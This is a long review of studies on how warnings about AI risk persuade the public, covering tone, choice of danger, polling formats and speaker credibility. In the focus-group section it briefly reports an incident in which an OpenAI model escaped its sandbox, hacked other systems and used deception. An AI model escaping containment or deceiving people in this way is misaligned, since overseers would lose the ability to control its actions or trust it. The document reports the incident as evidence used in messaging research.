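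Each article combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The risks they described were mostly errors, surveillance and lost skills, so the results may not apply to warnings about extinction. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, which probably made the article groups slightly more attentive than the control group. No participant read both articles, though people following a public debate might.

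### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

Johanna Roniger compared different tones in a 2023 experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

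The fearful article raised perceived risk most and the hopeful article raised it least. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated existential risk from AI a 7 on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it a 1 was a third of the control group's. But people found the fearful article less credible, which offset part of its effect.

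Roniger also asked participants whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.23 and only about a 30% chance of detecting one half that size. The result therefore doesn't show that hope raises support more than fear does, or that the two work equally well.

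People supported regulation more if they felt more afraid or if they thought regulation would be effective. Readers of the hopeful article believed more strongly that it would be effective. This belief, called response efficacy, also made the clearest difference in trials of fear appeals on other subjects. It may explain why the hopeful article, though less frightening, produced at least as much support.

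Support for a six-month pause on some AI development, by contrast, rose most among people who read the fearful article, and people who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. This makes sense, because people who have just read that researchers are making progress on safety have less reason to want a pause. A campaign for a pause may therefore need a more frightening message than a campaign for a regulator.

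Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intentions to learn more about AI risk and to talk about it. People who felt strong emotion, either fear or hope, had stronger intentions. Roniger did not report whether they later did either of these things.

Roniger's conclusions about emotions are less secure than those about the articles, because she randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings. People who already feared AI probably felt more fear as they read, and probably already favoured a pause. She also wrote only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the hopeful article's results. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes writing several versions of each kind of message, which is one way to reduce this problem. Roniger also says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and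 that her statistical analysis was somewhat messy.

Public opinion has also changed since 2023. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, a third of adults saw a high risk of extinction from AI. The poll's wording differed from Roniger's, but it's unlikely that only 2% of people would now choose the top of Roniger's scale without reading an article first. A frightening article has less room to raise perceived risk than it did in 2023, but there may be as much room as ever to persuade people that regulation would work.

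### When a warning makes the remedy look weak

If belief in regulation is so useful, a frightening message could do harm by making regulation seem hopeless. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

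After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence that testing can prevent harm. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if views had changed with how likely they would be if views had not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the change in views of AI's effect on society and 37 for the change in confidence in testing.

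The evidence for the result on testing is weaker than its Bayes factor of 37 suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after people read the Doomsday packet, in the same order for everyone, so people may have sounded less confident because the later questions were more likely to raise doubts. The same problem affects the questions about losing control. The question about society was identical both times, so the change in answers to it is more reliable. People who read calmer packets answered the same surveys, but the analysis of the Doomsday packet doesn't compare the two groups.

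If the drop in confidence is real, it matters for campaigns like the one for a Senate bill requiring independent testing. A writer who stresses that nobody understands these systems may convince readers that the systems are dangerous, but also that no test could make them safe. The writer could avoid this by explaining what a test can detect and what would happen to a system that failed it.

The main part of the study tested wording. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think", and others described them as mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. Writers can therefore probably avoid human terms without being much less persuasive, but the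 study didn't test these terms in warnings, where a sentence such as "the AI wants to escape" might have more effect than a mechanical description.

### What a probability answer measures

Many surveys ask people how likely AI is to cause extinction, but a change in their answers can be a misleading measure of whether a warning worked, as the early AI Impacts survey by Katja Grace and Nathan Young shows. Over four rounds, they asked people how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed each person one of eleven arguments and asked again. Listing counterarguments tended to lower people's estimates.

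In the main round of 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between those who raised and those who lowered their estimates about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was deliberately irrelevant. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. People rated it the third most compelling. It was also the third worst at raising estimates, so people may have noticed that something was missing. Overall, though, its results were similar to those of the real arguments.

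The public may still be able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Only about 45 people saw each argument, and about 16 of them would have changed their estimates. If one person in 45 jumps from 5% to 65%, the average rises by 1.3 points, as much as the average effect of the real arguments, so a strong argument and an irrelevant one can easily get similar results. The introduction may also have influenced people, since reading that there is an argument for a danger may make someone take the danger more seriously, whatever the argument says.

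For the same reason, Grace's ranking of the arguments is only a source of ideas for larger tests. Arguments that ordinary human activity could get out of hand, for instance because AI makes everything happen too fast, raised estimates the most. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent with its own goals came next, and the argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader of the survey suggested that some people may have lowered their answers towards the experts' number, since the expert argument mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example and the median estimate beforehand was 11%.

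The answers also depended on the format in which people gave them. Estimates were substantially lower when people chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made low answers seem more normal. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to select the same number twice.

Some individual answers are hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. In the first round, which included the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. People may have been responding to the overall impression that the matter was disputed.

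A percentage is therefore better evidence of how worried someone feels than of what they expect to happen. The same reader pointed out that the world would look different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Probability questions can still help compare groups, as long as everyone answers in the same format and a control group reads something irrelevant. But a change of one or two points isn't a good reason to choose one message over another, and campaigners who want support for a law should also ask about the law.

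### An hour of argument and discussion

A much longer message produced a larger change, but the study had no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that artificial superintelligence would cause human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as the possibility that training on human writing makes AI easier to align with human values. The audience also asked questions.

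About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. These figures exaggerate the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers reported the midpoint of the median range. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

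Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. Someone could therefore put the chance of extinction at 70% while expecting governments to prevent it. Such a person might be more willing to support a law than someone who thinks extinction is 70% likely whatever anyone does.

People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, which is too few to show a trend. However, the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have made some people realise how little they had known.

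The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares see the link between greater confidence and higher estimates as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with a confident speaker makes people more confident.

The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and half the attendees did not complete both surveys. The median estimate was already 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. A better test would randomly assign half the audience to an equally long talk on another subject and survey everyone again a month later.

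Estimates mostly rose at Harvard, where Soares could reply to each objection, but mostly fell in the AI Impacts survey when people saw objections without replies. The replies may not explain the difference, because the audiences and formats were also very different. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving people the same argument with either objections alone or objections and replies.

### Bringing the danger into the reader's life

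Stories can make a danger more vivid without adding arguments. In another early test, Tabi Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes and chemical weapons designed with AI. One version of each story described a single victim, and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. They measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after each person read one story.

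Every story raised concern, and the stories about one victim raised it slightly more. People found the single-victim stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. The most compelling story was a hypothetical one about someone harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, so a story may not need a real victim to be effective. The study measured only concern, so it doesn't show whether the stories made people more likely to support a law.

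*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories in which the reader is the main character. The stories were about science funding and attacks on satellites, but the method could be used for AI warnings. Participants answered questions about their lives, and an AI system used the answers to write the opening of a story in which something had gone wrong. In the science-funding story, they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut money for training. Participants then continued the story themselves for six or seven minutes, while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore.

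The researchers compared these people with two other groups, one that read a story by an expert and one that used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. There were 1,007 participants in the science-funding experiment and 894 in the satellite experiment. The table shows the effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite attacks |
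|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing about their own lives made both issues feel closer to participants, but it changed their attitudes toward satellite policy much more than toward science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer views about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The exercise improved attitudes among people who knew little about science funding, by 0.32 compared with the story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, but had almost no effect on everyone else.

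This resembles the pattern seen among newcomers at Harvard and in the old experiment in which a warning about a fictional drug worked far better than one about marijuana. If the pattern holds for AI, a personal story about losing a job may change few minds, because people have already heard so much about AI and jobs, while a story about an AI-assisted attack shutting down card payments might change more.

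Other explanations are possible. The team used more and better policy questions in the satellite experiment, partly because the first two had moved so little. In the science-funding experiment, the comparison story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, so it differed from the personal stories in mood as well as in who it was about. The researchers also measured everything straight after the task.

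The letters that AI wrote as if from parents' future children also used personal details but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy. The parents only read the letters, whereas these participants wrote much of the story. These participants also wrote about bad futures, and in the climate experiment, people's intentions rose after they imagined a bad future. No experiment has yet separated the effects of writing, personal detail and a bad outcome.

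Participants' comments show how personal stories can fail. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Roniger found a similar loss of credibility for her fearful article. Other participants became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy, so a personal story about AI would need to show how the proposed law could have changed the outcome. Personal stories could also make an invented danger feel as close as a real one.

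### Which outcomes changed

Of the studies of AI warnings in the table below, only Roniger's measured what people intended to do, and none recorded what they did. The studies of the Harvard event and the Doomsday packet each surveyed the same people before and after, so answering a survey twice may partly explain their results.

| Message | Belief | Policy support | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
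| Fearful article (Roniger) | Largest rise in perceived risk | Higher for regulation; largest rise for a pause | Slightly stronger intentions to read and talk about AI risk |
| Article on AI's risks (Palm and colleagues) | More negative about AI's effects | Slightly higher for regulation | Not measured |
| Doomsday packet (Hou and colleagues) | More negative about AI's effect on society; possibly less faith in testing | Not measured | Not measured |
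| Hopeful article (Roniger) | Smallest rise in perceived risk | Higher for regulation, with no significant difference from the other articles | Slightly stronger intentions to read and talk about AI risk |
| Fear followed by hope (Roniger) | Rise in perceived risk between the other two | Higher for regulation | No significant rise reported |
| One short argument (Grace) | Estimates up 1.3 points on average; mostly down when counterarguments appeared | Not measured | Not measured |
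| Talk and discussion (Kestin and Soares) | Average estimate up 6 points | Strong agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority up from 73% to 85% | Not measured |

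## Present harms or extinction: which AI dangers move people

After settling on a tone, writers still have to choose which danger to present. A thirty-second advertisement can show a teenager harmed by a chatbot or describe the end of humanity, but it has little time for both. People who think AI is dangerous disagree about which to choose.

### The dispute

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction are too abstract to make people act. They argue that people push away thoughts of death, as terror management theory holds. People also underestimate exponential growth, they argue, so a forecast in which AI speeds up its own improvement sounds like fiction. They add that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge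 having no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low overall but rose in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. However, a death in the news gives people a particular story to look up, so search volumes may reflect events more than which dangers people care about.

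Some people who work mainly on present harms give similar advice. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, co-director Amba Kak says AI has to matter to people as something that affects their "material lives". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further in *Scientific American* in 2023, arguing that AI already causes real harm and that talk of the end of humanity suits technology companies by drawing attention away from that harm.

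Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, disagrees with both groups. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by MIRI, the institute he runs, he argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so. Talking about smaller dangers instead directs attention to the wrong problem, and listeners notice that something is wrong. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. Politicians discussed it as ordinary regulation of a young industry. Soares thinks they had good reason to, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask only for a yearly report.

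Someone who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have escaped the governor's veto. Soares admits that the episode fits both views. He also reports that five of the seven national security professionals he asked to comment on his book about extinction praised it strongly. Most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment. The praise is some evidence that blunt warnings can persuade experienced officials, but it is not much evidence about how voters respond.

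### Ranking 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their view with 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

The researchers used best-worst scaling, which market researchers often call MaxDiff, to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen.

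Each person saw 15 screens of four messages, so each of the 18 messages came up about 3.3 times per person (15 × 4 ÷ 18), or roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared. Suppose a message appeared 3,500 times, and people picked it as best 700 times and as worst 1,225 times. Its score would be (700 − 1,225) ÷ 3,500, or −0.15. If people chose at random, every message would score about zero.

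Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also scored more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

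A theme's score depends heavily on how its three messages are worded. One mental-health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. Better-worded messages about extinction might also have scored higher. The agreement between demographic groups doesn't rule this out, because they all saw the same three messages.

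### What coming last means

Best-worst scaling compares messages only with one another. Respondents pick one best and one worst message on each screen, so the scores balance out around zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

Ranking messages by how compelling people find them doesn't show whether the messages change what people do. Suppose 5 people in 100 would sign a petition without seeing any message, 10 would sign after reading about extinction, and 12 would sign after reading about jobs. If most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message could rank last by a wide margin even though it doubled the number of signatures. The ranking could also be the same if none of the messages had any effect. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message and a record of who signed.

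People may also be wrong about what would move them. *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (LSE, 2026) describes a Facebook advertising experiment that the London School of Economics and its partners ran with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The advertisements reached more than 350,000 people in three British cities. People had said that polite invitations to climate events would appeal to them more, but urgent, directive messages did better in the trial.

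Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They are open about their campaigning aim and argue that the public must press politicians to regulate AI. They consider extinction a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do badly. But they wrote the messages themselves, and they present the test as confirming a case they had already made from psychology and opinion polls. The test would be worth repeating with three messages written by a group that favours extinction warnings.

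### Other comparisons between dangers

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms in a March 2026 randomised trial and measured how willing they were to act on each. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports the results. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

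Like Seismic, Social Change Lab wants to help campaigners. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety groups could use immediately. The index also shows only how the harms compare, not how many signatures each one produced.

Extinction came last in both countries, but the leading themes differed, so the evidence that extinction ranks low is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement. Environmental harm ranked first in Britain but was not among the six themes tested in America. Jobs did much worse in Britain than in America. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this may be because people in their focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

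Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People may find it easier to be angry about a data centre that raises their electricity bill than about a disaster that hasn't happened and has no obvious culprit. *UK Compass*, a 2026 project that tested five policy messages on British audiences, found that the strongest ones named who was responsible, what choice they were making and what should be done. A warning about extinction can do that too, for instance by naming the companies trying to build superintelligence.

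The essay also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest to date in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since signing a petition takes a minute and a march can take most of a day. The petitioners were also objecting to a building near their homes, which they might have opposed whatever was inside it.

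People take catastrophic dangers more seriously when they judge each danger separately. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Among voters nationally, 70% supported penalties if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant, but only 43% if it gave a student wrong answers. These voters were about as likely to support penalties for a rogue AI as for harm to a teenager. However, a power cut is much less extreme than extinction, and people can want to punish a company for something they think will never happen.

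In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Participants reported these changes themselves and could easily guess what the researcher hoped to hear. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people can't take in such a danger at all.

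People can also worry about AI without feeling personally threatened. Clearer Thinking measured concern about 16 AI issues and found that Americans worried more about AI's effects on society than on their own lives.

Extinction seems abstract partly because of how people write about it. In Ward's experiment, the hypothetical story about a nerve agent was the most compelling. The write-up, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, contrasts this story with a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells. Few readers can see why that request would be dangerous, while the danger of a nerve agent is obvious.

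### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that extinction warnings make people care less about present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

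The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows what the same headlines did to people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
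| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| They would have a significant impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would probably look significant by chance, so the table uses their corrected results. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in May, when ratings of how much those harms would matter if they occurred fell by 0.42. The fall did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every harm instead of one. Judging from the published p-values, the June results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on either ten-point scale unlikely.

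These results are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, at least in the minutes after they read a few headlines. They don't show that extinction warnings increase concern about present harms, since the only significant rise was in February and was smaller in June.

Participants in June consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. Oddly, they thought a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about the same impact as the present harms. Perhaps they found it hard to imagine something they considered so unlikely, or used the scale to show how seriously they took each subject.

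The experiments can't settle the wider argument about distraction, because critics worry about its effect on institutions as well as individuals. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, has argued that stressing hypothetical dangers diverts funding and lawmakers' attention from present harms.

Extinction warnings first got wide coverage in the spring of 2023, and institutions went on to address both present harms and existential risk. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million, more than twice its previous grant. President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the international AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what these institutions would have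 done without the extinction warnings.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that attention will spread from present harms to catastrophic ones. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws that require testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They accept that a campaign built on this anger could instead end with age limits on chatbots.

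*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British case in which concern about one harm led to a broader law. After the death of Molly Russell, a girl to whom Instagram's algorithm had shown harmful content, Parliament passed an Online Safety Act that covers far more than children's use of social media. Waging Nonviolence (2025) gives a less encouraging example. San Francisco banned facial recognition, but such victories stayed local and did not grow into a movement about AI's larger risks. Two examples can't show which outcome is more common, but a campaigner who hopes action on one harm will lead to action on wider risks would be wise to ask for testing and audits from the beginning.

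### A real incident in the focus groups

The research firm Engagious tested a script that included both present and future dangers. It ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of the script.

The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks. In July it supported the catastrophic part by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

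Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems and used deception. In August Engagious replaced the company leaders' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

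This suggests that extinction warnings may have failed partly because they lacked a real example. The incident didn't come close to killing anyone, but it gave listeners evidence that a system could do something its developers had not intended, which they would otherwise have had to take on trust.

Other changes to the script could explain some of the difference. Engagious also replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising. The August version admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Engagious did not test the script in a different order, so the groups don't show that a message has to begin with present harms.

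Participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted the government would enforce them competently. A campaign for a testing law may therefore not need to convince everyone that extinction is possible. It might still need to convince some people, since campaigning for a policy takes much more commitment than supporting it in a focus group.

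Focus groups can't show how common these reactions are, because they involve few people, who hear one another's answers and can be swayed by a confident speaker. They are mainly useful for suggesting explanations and wordings to test in larger experiments. A message that mentions both kinds of danger is worth testing this way, because it could begin with what people already care about and still be open about extinction, as Soares wants.

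### Starting from what people already believe

The incident may have worked because it contradicted a common belief that machines only do what people program them to do. Risk researchers can find such beliefs before they write anything by using the mental-models approach, which Baruch Fischhoff, Granger Morgan, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed at Carnegie Mellon University. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, in this case how a danger arises and what could stop it.

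The researchers first set out what experts know about the danger. Next they interview members of the public, starting with open questions such as "Tell me about radon." They then survey a larger group to measure how common each belief is. Finally, they write a message that addresses the gaps and errors that matter most for people's decisions, and test drafts on new readers.

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, shows why this is useful. Radon decays within days, and ventilation can solve the problem, but some people the team interviewed thought it contaminates a house permanently, so they saw no point in testing for it. One sentence about decay might have helped them, whereas a more frightening leaflet would not have.

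Nobody seems to have carried out the whole procedure for AI risk, but Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* provides some of the material. In 2023 the research organisation asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the CAIS statement, which named pandemics and nuclear war as other dangers that deserve priority. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. Some people gave more than one reason, and others gave none that fitted a category.

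| Reason for disagreeing | Share | What a message could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Why AI needs attention too, without ranking it against war or climate change |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | How a failure could become that severe, or why lesser disasters also matter |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | Why preparation has to start early |
| People will stay in control | 9% | Why developers can't fully predict what a trained system will do |
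| AI has benefits | 9% | How safety rules could leave the benefits in place |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | How a system without feelings or consciousness could do damage |
| It's science fiction | 3% | What AI systems have already done |

The most common reason was partly a reaction to the statement, because many people objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". These people might have accepted a message that simply called AI dangerous. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems matter more (43% vs. 28%), and many respondents mentioned climate change.

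The people who said AI was not yet a threat often seemed to think no further argument was needed. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". More detail about how terrible extinction would be doesn't answer that objection, which is about what AI can do and how much time is left. Many of these people had probably used much better systems by 2026, so a writer would need to ask again before relying on the 2023 answers.

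Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons and may give plausible ones when asked. If so, answering the stated objection won't change their minds. The participants came from an online panel, and the percentages are not estimates for the whole country. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies used a newer method with a larger group. It recorded 1,087 Americans' spoken answers to open questions about AI and sorted the transcripts by topic.

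Mental-models research starts from what experts know, which makes it harder to apply to AI than to radon. Experts agree that radon decays, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI is an imminent danger to humanity. A writer can correct the belief that AI only does what people program it to do, but can't treat doubts about extinction as the same kind of mistake, because many experts share them.

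### Did 2026 change the answer?

In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues offered an explanation for why extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement. They suggested that "much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the danger, because people fear death and have a poor grasp of exponential growth. In a poll a year later, about a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI or gave a similarly strong answer. People's basic psychology can't have changed in a year, so these traits can't be as great an obstacle as the explanation implies.

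The 2026 polls mostly used different questions from the earlier ones, so it is uncertain how much worry has risen. Accounts of the earlier trend also conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60%, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite Seismic's June 2025 survey.

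The causes are also unclear. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators to spread warnings, so extinction messages may have caused some of the rise. But AI also became much more capable, the Hugging Face incident happened, and prominent people issued new warnings in September. Any of these could have worried people who never saw a campaign video.

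The ranking from 2025 has held up better than the psychological explanation. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, about twice as many people saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. Extinction is therefore still a poor opening for a campaigner who wants to start with the danger that worries the most people.

The 2026 polls don't show whether worry about extinction leads people to act. In Jain's poll that summer, most voters who thought extinction likely did not name AI as one of their top two issues. The Seismic and Social Change Lab tests both came before the Hugging Face incident, so none of their extinction messages could mention it. A new trial could compare a message about the incident with messages about jobs and children, include a group that sees no message, and count how many people in each group sign a petition.

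## Who gives the warning, how certain they sound, and attacks on their motives

Whether a warning persuades people can depend on who gives it. Listeners usually ask whether the speaker knows the subject (competence) and has a reason to mislead them (motive). In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as atomic submarines. They attributed each article either to a source the students trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students changed their minds when they trusted the source. A month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the arguments better than who had made them.

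Speakers with a bad reputation can still persuade people by arguing against their own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read a convicted criminal's views on the courts. He had little influence on them when he argued for weaker prosecutors, but persuaded them when he argued for stronger ones.

### Company leaders who warn about their own products

Heads of AI companies should be very credible sources of warnings about AI, because they know more than most people about what the systems can do, and their warnings may put off customers and invite regulation. But listeners can also see how these executives might gain. Calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful, and strict rules may burden a large company less than its smaller rivals. People may also wonder why the executives keep building something they fear.

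A calculation with invented numbers shows why this weakens the warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. She believes an independent scientist would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. If the scientist warns her, she should raise her estimate to 67%. She believes a company leader would also warn 80% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract attention and investors. If he warns her, she should raise her estimate only to 25%, even if she doesn't think he is lying.

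This kind of suspicion may be one reason warnings from company leaders did not convince the conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups. Independent scientists and former employees have less to gain, although they may still want funding, attention or revenge. Researchers could measure how much such suspicion matters by attributing the same warning to several speakers.

### Ranges and vague hedges

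Speakers who admit uncertainty may seem more honest but less competent. Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic studied how people react when a government agency describes a health risk as a range instead of a single number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of such research, reports that in these and later studies 25% to 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

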